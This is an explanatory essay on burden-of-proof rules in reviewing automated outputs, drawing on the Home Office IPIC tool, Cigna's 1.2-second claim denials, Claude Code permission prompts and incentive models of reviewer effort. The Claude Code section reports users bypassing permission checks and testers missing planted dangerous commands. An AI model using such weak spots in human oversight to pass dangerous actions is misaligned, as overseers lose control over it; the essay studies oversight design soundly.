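# Burden-of-Proof Rules in the Review of Automated Outputs

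## Default approval and the burden of proof in review

Many organisations have a reviewer, either a person or a second model, check an automated system's outputs before they affect people. These outputs may be labels, decisions, recommendations, code changes or mathematical proofs. A burden-of-proof rule sets what the reviewer must show to let an output through and what they must show to stop it. A procedure can have such a rule even if nobody wrote it down, because the on-screen form may require more work for one choice than for the other.

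The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to search immigration records and recommend what officials should do next about a particular person. The training materials mention applications from EU citizens to stay in the country, bail conditions and deportations. An official then accepts or rejects the recommendation. According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, which draws on documents the campaign group obtained after a year of freedom-of-information requests, officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance.

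The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that staff make the decisions, and that they have no targets for how many recommendations to accept or reject. That is some reassurance about quotas, but officials with long lists of cases must still write something for one choice and not the other. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* summarises an October 2026 Open Rights Group report that still lists IPIC among the department's tools.

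### Verdicts and mistakes

Reviewers *clear* an output when they let it through and *flag* it when they object to it. Both terms refer to the output, not to the person it affects. An official who accepts a recommendation to deport someone has cleared that recommendation, even if the result is bad for the person.

A reviewer can err by letting a faulty output through, which is a *false clearance* (some studies call this undercorrection or over-acceptance), or by stopping a sound one, which is a *false flag* (overcorrection or over-rejection). The number of each depends partly on the reviewer's skill and partly on the *error rate*, *p*, the share of outputs that are faulty before review. If *p* is zero, false clearances cannot happen and every flag is false.

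*Automation bias*, a well-known source of false clearances, is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives this definition and notes that in severe cases people follow the system despite contrary evidence in front of them. The paper distinguishes errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. False clearances in a queue like IPIC's are mostly errors of commission, because the official follows a faulty recommendation shown on the screen. People can also trust automation too little, and the paper includes a case in which such distrust caused the harm.

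Automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer that laboratory experiments can measure, whereas the burden of proof is part of the review procedure. They are easy to confuse because they produce the same record. A reviewer with no special faith in the software may still approve everything because approving takes one click and the queue is long. Training that reviewer to be more sceptical of machines would not address the cause.

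### From courts to review queues

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two separate duties. The *burden of production* is the duty to bring forward enough evidence for the court to consider a point. The *burden of persuasion* is the duty to convince the court, and the party who carries it loses if the court remains undecided. In an English criminal trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence has the burden of producing some evidence of it. The prosecution then has the burden of persuading the jury that the defendant did not act in self-defence. A separate rule, the *standard of proof*, sets how thoroughly a party must persuade. In a criminal trial the jury must be sure of guilt, while in most civil cases a claim need only be more likely true than not.

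Burden-of-proof rules matter most when evidence is thin, either because nobody has looked for it or because the person who would need to look cannot. They hardly matter when both sides have presented everything and the answer is plain. In the British Post Office scandal, a faulty accounting system showed money missing from local branches, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, since people were readier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were thieves than that the software was faulty. But the burden of proof also played a part, because English courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Sub-postmasters had to produce that evidence, although they could see very little of how the system worked.

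Under *default approval*, an output in a review queue passes if the reviewer says nothing about it. The output is presumed sound, so anyone who wants to stop it has both the burden of naming a fault and the burden of convincing whoever reads the objection. The standard of proof is usually unstated, so reviewers decide for themselves how sure they must be before they object.

A trial has two parties, and the one who stands to lose has a strong reason to look for evidence. In most review queues, however, the same person investigates and decides, so if the reviewer does not look for faults in an output, nobody else will. A presumption that works tolerably in a trial can therefore do much more damage in a review queue.

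### Four possible rules

A review procedure can require reasons for approval only, for rejection only, for both or for neither. The last column shows what a reviewer who has not examined the output can still do under each rule.

| Reasons required for | To clear | To flag | Open to a reviewer who has not looked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither verdict | A click | A click | Either verdict |
| Flags only | A click | A stated fault | Clearing |
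| Clearances only | Evidence that the output is sound | A click | Flagging |
| Both verdicts | Evidence that the output is sound | A stated fault | Neither, short of making something up |

Under default approval, an output passes unless the reviewer objects, and passing it requires no reason. The flags-only rule is the plainest form because it makes objecting more work. IPIC is an example, as is ordinary code review on GitHub, where many programmers store and check shared code. GitHub's documentation for submitting reviews by program requires written text when the reviewer comments or requests changes, but makes it optional for an approval. GitHub may not have intended this as a policy on scrutiny, since programmers need an explanation only when they have something to fix. A queue that requires no reasons at all can also amount to default approval if outputs pass whenever the reviewer does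 not object.

Under a *one-sided rule*, reviewers must give reasons for only one verdict. Usually they must justify flagging an output but not clearing it, so outputs are presumed sound. If they must instead justify only clearances, outputs are presumed faulty, and a hurried reviewer would be tempted to block everything.

Under the *two-sided rule*, a reviewer must support either verdict with evidence, by naming a problem or showing why the output can be cleared. In legal terms, both verdicts carry a burden of production. The rule does not settle the burden of persuasion. A reviewer may search honestly, find no fault, and still be unable to show that the output is sound. The procedure must provide for that case separately, for instance by holding the output back or passing it to someone else.

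### What an accuracy figure hides

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 50 of them are faulty, so *p* is 5%. One reviewer approves everything without reading it. Another reads carefully, catches 80% of the faults, and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs. The figures in the table are averages over many such batches, so some are not whole numbers.

| | Clears everything | Reads carefully |
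|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs flagged | 0 | 40 |
| Faulty outputs cleared (false clearances) | 50 | 10 |
| Sound outputs cleared | 950 | 902.5 |
| Sound outputs flagged (false flags) | 0 | 47.5 |
| Correct verdicts | 950 (95%) | 942.5 (94.25%) |
| Faulty share of what gets through | 5% | 1.1% |

The reviewer who reads nothing is right 95% of the time, slightly more often than the careful reviewer. Out of 1,000 outputs, the careful reviewer wrongly rejects about 48 sound ones (5% of 950) and catches 40 faulty ones (80% of 50). At these rates, the careful reviewer would be more accurate only if *p*, the share of outputs that are faulty, rose above about 5.9%.

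Yet the first reviewer contributes nothing, because all 50 faults pass through and the 950 sound outputs would have passed without review. The careful reviewer removes 40 of the 50 faults but also flags 47.5 sound outputs, which then need a second look. Fewer than half of the 87.5 flags point to a real fault. Leaving aside reading time, this trade is worth making once a false clearance does about 1.2 times as much harm as a false flag. For a wrongful deportation or a deleted database, the ratio is presumably far higher.

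Approval rates are no easier to interpret. The careful reviewer approves about 91% of outputs. A reviewer who approves 97% might be inattentive, or might be making no mistakes on a system with a 3% error rate. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as how long each verdict took or how the same people behaved on another task. Two documented cases each provide one of these kinds of evidence.

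### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States. Cigna keeps a list, known as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepts for each illness. Software compares incoming claims with the list and turns down those that do not match. A medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, then signs the denial, and the patient gets the bill. The denial is the automated output, which the doctor *clears* by signing.

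Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors signed more than 300,000 of these denials, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or roughly 100 hours in total. One director signed 121,000 of them. Former employees said doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds. The company also sent its directors a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they handled PXDX cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete", said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and rejected the description of doctors denying claims unexamined as "incorrect". It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

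Nobody knows how many of the denials were wrong. The patient at the centre of the story, himself a physician, was refused a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. One reversal cannot establish an error rate, and neither could appeals as a whole, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. But a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on a denial can hardly have caught any errors, so almost all the wrong denials must have gone through.

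An ordinary medical denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests on the list, so Cigna had been paying many such claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding to PXDX a nerve test for which it was paying every claim unreviewed. It estimated that the change would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it went ahead. This switched the default from paying to refusing, but according to the former employees, no doctor opened the file either before or after the change.

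### Permission prompts for a coding agent

The other case involves far more decisions, each with lower stakes. In manual mode, Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks the user's permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts.

Most of the commands are probably harmless, as the company acknowledges, so the 97% approval rate might reflect attentive users with little to object to. But users reject 39% of the plans of work that the agent presents for approval, which suggests that they will say no when they engage with what it proposes, and that they review single commands less closely. The comparison is only suggestive, since a user can dislike a plan that has nothing dangerous in it, and plans may be wrong more often than single commands. The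 settings that users choose also suggest limited scrutiny of commands. 62% of users have at some time either bypassed permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic published these figures to justify handing most of the approvals to an automated classifier, so it had an incentive to make manual review look bad. But its direct test, in which paid testers caught a planted dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, supports the same interpretation.

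### When the law asks for a human

Both queues included a person, which is often all that the law requires. Many American states require an insurer's doctors to review claims before the company rejects them on medical grounds. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world and found that 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known of these is the European Union's data protection law. Green argues that most research shows people cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore make faulty systems seem more legitimate than they are. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to the government agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before using it, the agency would have to justify the choice in writing, with evidence that any human oversight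 works, and win public approval for it.

Regulators have begun to ask for more than a signature. Under updated ICO guidance, as summarised by the British law firm Stevens & Bolton, rubber-stamping does not count as meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output, and be able to challenge or override it. An official could meet all of those conditions and still press "accept" without reading. Where approval needs no reason, the file shows only a name and a time, whether the approval was considered or reflexive. At Cigna, only the time revealed the practice of reflexive approval.

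## Why a reviewer gains by approving without looking

Checking takes effort, most outputs are sound, and a missed fault may never have consequences for the reviewer who missed it. A small model of one reviewer and one output shows when the reviewer does better by approving without checking.

### The inspection threshold

Suppose the output arrives under default approval and is faulty with probability *p*. Inspecting it takes the reviewer *c* in time and attention, and finds a fault, if there is one, with probability *q*. Flagging a fault takes a further *f*, because the reviewer must write up the objection and defend it. If a fault gets through, somebody discovers it later with probability *d*, and the reviewer then loses *L*, perhaps a bonus or a weekend spent on repairs. The reviewer wants to minimize the expected total loss, including time and effort.

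Clearing the output unseen costs *p* · *dL* on average. Inspecting costs *c* every time. The reviewer also pays *f* with probability *pq*, after finding a fault, and still faces the expected penalty *dL* with probability *p*(1 − *q*), after overlooking one. The total is *c* + *pqf* + *p*(1 − *q*)*dL*. Subtracting this from the cost of clearing unseen leaves *pq*(*dL* − *f*) − *c*, so inspection pays only if

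*p* · *q* · (*dL* − *f*) > *c*

The left side is the chance that an inspection finds a fault, multiplied by what the reviewer saves by reporting it. If *dL* is smaller than *f*, the reviewer would not report even a fault in plain view.

Suppose *q* = 0.8 and, in the same units, *c* = 5, *dL* = 100 and *f* = 20. Then *q*(*dL* − *f*) is 64, and the reviewer gains by inspecting only when *p* is above 5/64, or about 7.8%.

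| Error rate (*p*) | Cost of clearing unseen | Cost of inspecting | Reviewer's choice | Faults released per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 8.6 | Inspect | 20 |
| 5% | 5 | 6.8 | Clear unseen | 50 |
| 2% | 2 | 5.7 | Clear unseen | 20 |

Better automation therefore weakens review. When the error rate falls from 10% to 5%, the number of mistakes that get past the reviewer rises from 20 to 50. At 2%, the system makes a fifth as many mistakes as at 10%, but the same number, 20, get past the reviewer.

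In the model, the reviewer never flags a sound output. The careful reviewer in the previous section wrongly flagged 5% of them, and if each of those flags also costs 20, the threshold rises to about 9.2%. Setting *f* to zero lowers the threshold only to 6.25%, because looking still costs the reviewer 5 units and clearing costs nothing.

The chance of discovery, *d*, matters more. If it fell to a fifth of its value, *dL* would be 20, the same as *f*, and no error rate would make inspection worthwhile. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. If wrongful denials came to light only through appeals, a doctor facing a penalty of 400 units would expect to lose just 20.

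### Paying for vigilance

An employer could respond by increasing what the reviewer stands to lose by missing a fault, or by offering an equivalent reward for catching it. In the worked example, the reviewer will inspect only if *dL* exceeds 332.5 at a 2% error rate, 645 at 1%, and 6,270 at 0.1%. Each tenfold drop in the error rate requires a roughly tenfold increase in that loss or reward.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of their work, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. A firm may then delay adopting a better system, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps staff engaged. It may do so even when a person and an AI together would produce the best result.

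Cachon points out in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that making inspection easier also helps. If better tools cut *c* from 5 to 1 in the worked example, the threshold would drop to about 1.6%, so the reviewer would inspect at 2%.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organisation that gives the final say either to a person or to an AI. When the AI decides, the person's effort matters only in cases the AI fails to resolve. A person with the final say works harder, because their own findings take precedence. In both cases, the person puts in less effort as the AI improves, so the organisation may do better with a less reliable AI than the best one available.

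Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that no pay scheme can solve this problem if it rewards only accuracy. In their model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to make, not just whether to look. Each increase in effort is more burdensome than the last and catches fewer additional errors, though full effort catches them all. The reviewer knows the error rate and the pay rule, and weighs the value of the expected pay against the burden of the effort.

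The employer cannot see the reviewer's effort, so pay depends only on which final answers are correct. This pay rule includes a fee per correct answer, a bonus for overall accuracy, random spot checks, and comparison with other reviewers' answers.

Their first result, Theorem 3.1, assumes linear pay, which rises by the same amount for each additional correct answer, and a risk-neutral reviewer, who values a gamble at its average payout. To sustain a given level of effort, the expected pay per task must be at least *C*/*p*, where *C* is a constant that depends on that level.

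Theorem 3.2 drops both restrictions. Pay can follow any curve, provided that another correct answer never reduces it, and the reviewer may dislike risk. The expected pay must then be worth at least *C* · log(1/*p*) to the reviewer, where the constant *C* again depends on the effort wanted. This bound also grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

In the proof, a final answer is wrong only when the AI errs, which happens with probability *p*, and the reviewer misses the error. A little more effort therefore raises accuracy by only *p* times the improvement in detection. To make that effort worthwhile, pay must rise with accuracy at a rate of at least some constant divided by *p*. If pay is linear in accuracy, this rate is the same at every level of accuracy, so total pay must also grow as 1/*p*.

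A curved rule can save money by keeping pay nearly flat at low accuracy and raising it steeply near perfection. But the proof requires one fixed rule to sustain effort at every error rate, so at an accuracy of *x*, pay must rise at a rate of at least a constant divided by 1 − *x*. Those increases add up to a logarithm, which grows without limit as *x* approaches 1.

The two results differ greatly in practical importance. If the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the minimum under linear pay rises a hundredfold, while the general minimum only triples for a risk-neutral reviewer. Theorem 3.2 therefore leaves open whether a well-designed curve would be affordable at realistic error rates. The proof also doesn't cover an employer who rewrites the rule each time the system improves. As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks, so that the employer, rather than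 the AI, determines how often effort is rewarded.

### Workers who could do the task themselves

Many people who review an AI's work could have done the task without it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to the AI and accept the result unchecked, or give it to the AI and check the result. Workers differ in how fast they do the task and how well they detect the AI's errors.

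In the model, two workers with almost identical checking ability can behave quite differently. One does everything by hand, while the other, who is very slightly better at checking, gives everything to the AI. This happens because a worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best share is either none or all.

Workers switch abruptly between manual work and delegation, but among those who already delegate, checking effort rises gradually from zero as their ability improves. Huang and colleagues show in an extension that the switch becomes smoother if delegating each additional share of the work costs more than the last.

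Training workers to check better can therefore lower the quality of their work. A modest improvement in checking can lead a worker to stop doing the job by hand while they still miss most of the AI's errors. A better AI can also lower quality among weak checkers by making delegation more attractive. In the paper's main numerical example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI only 65%, yet some workers delegate without checking because it saves them so much effort.

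Huang and colleagues illustrated how to fit the model to data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician labelled 44.7% of the cases entirely correctly when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI, which scored 36.8% by itself. Using the AI cut the average time per case by about a third. From these figures they infer that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. If *q* were that low in the worked example, inspection would be worthwhile only when more than two-thirds of outputs were faulty. Data from one clinician cannot test the theory, but they show that *q* might be far below 0.8.

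A better AI can still improve work overall. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who divides limited effort among projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, they spend less effort on each project and complete more of them, and total performance keeps rising as the AI improves. If they overrate the AI, they cut their effort too much, and performance can fall over some range of AI improvement. If they underrate it, performance still rises, but more slowly.

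In the inspection model, a reviewer who believes the error rate is 5% approves every output without looking. If the true rate is 10%, 100 faults per 1,000 outputs get through, instead of the 20 that would get through if the reviewer knew the true rate.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether changing the payoffs changes behaviour. In their model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone, which takes effort. The person accepts whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus an allowance for effort. That allowance is the cost of the effort divided by how much more a right answer pays than a wrong one. If the effort costs 1 penny and a right answer pays 10 pence more than a wrong one, a person who would be right 80% of the time accepts answers from an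 AI that is right 70% of the time.

A bonus for correctly solving the problem alone can cancel this bias. The bonus should equal the cost of the effort divided by the person's chance of being right, or 1.25 pence in this example.

In the experiment, 180 online participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images, with an AI's suggestion and its confidence shown beside each. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a fixed 3-pence bonus if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. A third earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 6-pence bonus that applied only to images where the AI's confidence was low. Each scheme paid at most £1.80.

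| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Correct answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses sharply reduced acceptance, but accuracy changed by only about one percentage point in either direction. The targeted bonus raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images where people tend to outperform the AI. It also increased mental load, and participants offered it finished fewer images.

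The last row of the table suggests that participants could game the bonus by remembering the AI's answer, choosing to "solve" the image, and entering the same answer. A match alone does not prove copying, because someone who looks carefully will often agree with the AI. However, some participants wrote that, to collect the bonus, they chose to solve images where they already agreed with the AI. A bonus for independent work is therefore a poor substitute for a bonus for finding faults.

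### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua ran a field test of whether better AI reduces human effort. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so he could score every decision. The recruiters earned an hourly wage plus up to $20 for accuracy.

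Some recruiters worked without AI, some had an almost perfect AI, and the rest had one that was right about 85% or 75% of the time. Dell'Acqua told those with AI how accurate it was and let them practise with it. The main results cover the last 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 10 to 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, and followed the AI's advice more often. They did not click on significantly fewer sections of the applications, the study's other measure of effort. The comparison with recruiters who had no AI complicates the "falling asleep" interpretation. Those recruiters averaged about 20 seconds per application, and the group with the 85% AI spent only a second or two less, which could easily be chance. The time gap between the two AI groups seems to come more from the weaker AI making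 people work harder than from the stronger one making them slack off.

The evidence on accuracy is less conclusive. Recruiters with the weaker AI made the right decision about whether to interview about 75.4% of the time, compared with about 74.4% for those with the stronger AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The weaker AI's advantage approached statistical significance only on a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, with p-values of 0.05 to 0.06.

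Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the result on time and effort. He also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters with the stronger AI read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the others read that theirs had performed "well" and made "some". The wording could account for part of the effect.

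The two AIs had error rates of 15% and 25%, far higher than those of many working systems. Errors that frequent give a recruiter good reason to look at every application, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when errors are rare, which is when the theorems predict that effort collapses.

### Reviewers who care, and reviewers who add nothing

The models assume reviewers work only to earn a reward or avoid a penalty, but many also care about getting the answer right. In an experiment by Holstein and colleagues, participants solved about half the images themselves without any bonus for doing so, though they earned money for correct answers and may have expected to beat the AI on the harder images.

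A missed fault matters more to a reviewer who cares about accuracy, but the decision to inspect still depends on *p*. Suppose a missed fault troubles the reviewer as much as a further expected penalty of 100, so that *dL* is effectively 200. The threshold falls from 7.8% to about 3.5%, and the reviewer still approves without looking at 2%. Satisfaction from catching faults is also rare when faults are rare. A sense of duty about the checking itself, however, lowers *c* on every output, sound or faulty. In the original example, *c* would have to be below 1.28 for the reviewer to inspect at 2%.

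Approving unseen can also be the right choice for everyone. If *dL* reflects all the harm that a missed fault does, and the reviewer's costs are the only costs of checking, then inspection at a 2% error rate isn't worth the effort. The problem arises when most of the harm falls on someone else. Suppose a missed fault does 1,000 units of harm, of which the reviewer expects to bear 100. At a 2% error rate, inspecting an output would take 5 units of effort and save an average of about 15.7 units of harm, after allowing for the cost of flags, but the reviewer would still approve it unseen.

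In other cases inspection achieves nothing because the reviewer is worse at the task than the system. Collins points out that Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the stronger AI. Using their own judgement lowered that to about 74%, which suggests they overruled the AI too readily.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them, according to Wharton Human AI Research. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, when both often rested on the same information. More information about the case did improve their performance. A person can therefore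 add something to an AI's work when they have information that the AI lacks.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports a separate experiment on fact-checking, in which people made less effort when the AI was confident, but also gave its predictions too little weight. The paper's best policy for dividing the work leaves the cases where the AI is confident to the AI alone.

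## How requiring evidence for either verdict changes the reviewer's choice

A reviewer deciding whether to inspect an output compares what they expect if they look with what they expect if they don't. Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, calls these the *research payoff* and the *default payoff*. The incentive to investigate is the difference between them, so an organisation can strengthen it by making investigation more rewarding or an uninformed decision less comfortable. Stephenson writes about judges, legislators and regulators, but the same comparison applies to someone working through a review queue.

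A bonus for catching faults raises the research payoff but, as the previous section showed, has to grow as faults become rarer. A two-sided rule instead lowers the default payoff, because it penalizes the reviewer for every output they clear without examining it, whether or not the output is faulty.

### What an empty justification costs

In this example, the reviewer from the previous section faces an error rate of 2%, with *c* = 5, *q* = 0.8, *dL* = 100 and *f* = 20. Under default approval, their average loss per output is 5.72 if they inspect and 2 if they clear it unseen, so they do not inspect.

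Now suppose that every clearance needs a written justification, which costs *w* = 1 to write. A reviewer who has inspected the output can describe what they checked. One who has not can still write an *empty justification*, a reason that anybody could have given without examining the output. It also costs 1, but somebody catches it with probability *a*, and the reviewer then receives a penalty *F* = 100.

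| Expected cost per output | Inspect | Clear unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Looking | 5.00 | 0 |
| Writing up the faults found | 0.32 | 0 |
| Penalties for faults that get through | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Writing justifications for clearances | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Penalties for empty justifications | 0 | 100*a* |
| Total | 6.70 | 3 + 100*a* |

Inspection has the lower cost for the reviewer only if *a* exceeds about 3.7%. If nobody checks the justifications, *a* is zero and the reviewer keeps clearing outputs without inspecting them, at a cost of 3 instead of 2. The same 20 faults per 1,000 outputs get through. The organisation also has 1,000 written justifications that contain no information about the outputs but make its files look like records of careful review.

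In general, inspection pays if

*pq*(*dL* − *f* + *w*) + *aF* > *c*

The first term is almost the same as under default approval. It includes *w* because a reviewer who finds a fault no longer has to write a clearance. This term shrinks towards zero as the system improves, but *aF* does not depend on the error rate. Even when faults are extremely rare, the reviewer still inspects as long as *aF* exceeds *c*, which here requires *a* to be above 5%.

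| Error rate (*p*) | Expected penalty *dL* needed under default approval | Detection rate *a* needed under the two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 145 | 1.8% |
| 2% | 332.5 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 645 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 6,270 | 4.9% |
| Approaching zero | No finite amount | 5% |

Under default approval, a reviewer who approves outputs without looking can be caught only on the few that turn out to be faulty. Under the two-sided rule, every output approved this way carries an empty justification that somebody might notice, including the 98% that are sound. Yin and colleagues' theorems do not rule this out, because they cover pay that depends only on whether the final answers are correct.

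The 3.7% figure depends on the size of the penalty and the accuracy of the audits. Only the product *aF* matters, so with a penalty of 10 the organisation would have to catch 37% of empty justifications, and a penalty below 3.7 would not be enough even if it caught all of them. If auditors wrongly penalise 5% of honest clearances, then at the original penalty they must catch about 8.6% of the empty ones to keep the reviewer looking. Auditors who cannot tell honest clearances from empty ones add almost nothing to the incentive to look, however many people they punish.

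The reviewer's choice also depends on how much effort it takes to fake a justification. If software drafts an empty justification with no effort from the reviewer, while an honest one still takes 1 unit, *a* must exceed 4.7% for the reviewer to inspect. But if fabricating the required evidence would take more than about 4.7 units, the reviewer will inspect even without audits.

### Objecting without looking

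An honest flag carries a loss of 20 for the reviewer, but one who has not inspected the output could just write "the reasoning here seems unreliable." Suppose such an invented flag carries a loss of 1, and that with probability *h* somebody discovers it was baseless and imposes a penalty *G* of 100. The expected loss is 1 + 100*h*, and inspection has a lower expected loss only if *h* exceeds about 5.7%.

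That is two percentage points higher than the detection rate for empty clearances. An invented flag stops the output, so the reviewer avoids any loss from a missed fault, a benefit worth 2 units at a 2% error rate. A rule that enforces the evidence requirement equally for both verdicts therefore still gives the reviewer a slight incentive to object.

Under a two-sided rule, the reviewer can do a *real inspection*, clear the output with an *empty justification*, or object without having looked, which is called *defensive flagging*. The detection rates determine which option is best for the reviewer.

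| Detection rates | Cost of inspecting | Cost of an empty clearance | Cost of an invented flag | Reviewer's choice | Per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 1%, *h* = 10% | 6.7 | 4 | 11 | Empty justification | 20 faults released |
| *a* = 10%, *h* = 2% | 6.7 | 13 | 3 | Defensive flagging | 980 sound outputs flagged |
| *a* = 10%, *h* = 10% | 6.7 | 13 | 11 | Real inspection | 4 faults released |

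In the middle row, the organisation checks clearances carefully but accepts flags without checking them. The reviewer flags all 1,000 outputs, so no faults get through at first. Whoever handles the flags then has to find the 20 real faults with no help from the reviewer, and may well start dismissing flags without reading them.

With no checks on either verdict, the reviewer loses 1 for an invented flag and 3 for an empty clearance, so the model predicts that the reviewer would object to everything. Few workplaces would tolerate that for long, which in the model means that *h* rises quickly as flags accumulate. Requiring real work for an objection also discourages invented flags. If an objection took the full effort of 20, flagging without looking would never benefit the reviewer. But that effort also discourages reviewers from reporting faults they have found, so an organisation that makes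 honest objections easier has to check more of them.

An effective rule can also force inspections that aren't worth doing. If a missed fault does 1,000 units of harm in total, as in the previous section's example, inspection and paperwork are worth the effort only when the error rate is above about 0.8%, and the threshold is higher once auditing is included. Even at error rates below 0.8%, a detection rate of 5% would get the reviewer to inspect every output, at a net loss.

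### Taking away the comfortable choice

Economists have reached a similar idea. In *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, Szalay (2005) asks how someone who delegates a decision (the *principal*) can get the person making it (the *agent*) to find out the facts first. The two agree on which decision is best in each situation. Their interests differ only because the agent does all the work of finding out the facts but gets only part of the benefit.

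Szalay's introductory example has three possible situations, which we can call low, middle and high, each with a matching action. The middle situation has a probability of one quarter and the others three eighths each. Each party loses nothing if the agent chooses the matching action, 4 if the choice is one step off, and 16 if it is two steps off. An agent who doesn't know which situation holds picks the middle action, since it is never more than one step off.

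| Agent's expected payoff | Middle action allowed | Middle action banned |
|---|---|---|
| Decides without finding out | −3 | −7 |
| Finds out first (before the cost of doing so) | 0 | −1 |
| Gain from finding out | 3 | 6 |

With all three actions available, the agent will find out the facts only if that costs less than 3. The principal gains another 3 from a well-informed decision, so the two together would benefit at any cost up to 6. Banning the middle action doubles the agent's gain from finding out, from 3 to 6, because the ban hurts an informed agent only in the quarter of cases where the middle action was right but hurts an uninformed agent every time. The agent will then find out the facts whenever doing so benefits the two together.

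The ban also causes losses, because the agent must now choose wrongly whenever the middle action is right. It raises the two parties' combined payoff only if the cost of finding out is between 3 and 4. At a cost of 3.5, the principal's payoff rises from −3 to −1, while the agent's falls from −3 to −4.5. Both would be better off if the principal paid the agent between 1.5 and 2. At a cost of 5, the ban still makes the agent find out, but the combined payoff falls.

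In the full model, the agent chooses from a continuous range, and working harder raises the chance of learning the truth. The best contract removes only a band of choices around the one an uninformed agent would make, and a wider band makes the agent work harder. The band is useful for agents who care a good deal about the decision, but not for those who hardly care or who would work hard anyway. In one numerical example, the best band covers about 4.5% of the range when all situations are equally likely, and about 17% when nearly all the probability is at the two ends.

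Szalay suggests that courts work this way. A judge who has not studied the case might like to compromise, but has to convict or acquit.

### Why approval has to stay available

In a review queue, as in this model, the reviewer may not examine the outputs even if the reviewer and the organisation want exactly the same ones cleared. Default approval lets a reviewer comfortably approve an output without examining it, and requiring evidence for either verdict makes that choice less comfortable.

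The resemblance is weaker because the comfortable choice differs. In Szalay's example, it is a compromise that an informed agent would want only a quarter of the time, whereas in a yes-or-no review it is approval, which is also the right verdict on 98% of outputs. An organisation that banned approval would block every output. It can only make approval more burdensome, and the burden has to fall on reviewers who have not examined the output.

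Szalay also considers a version of the model where the agent responds to money. The principal lets an agent who admits to having learned nothing take the middle action, but pays them less. That agent then has a reason to lie and say they investigated and found the middle action to be right. To discourage this lie, the principal has to distort the decision for agents who really did find that a moderate action was best. Szalay proves that no contract based on the agent's reports alone can produce both the ideal amount of effort and the ideal decisions. A reviewer can likewise say "I checked it and found nothing wrong" whether or not it is true.

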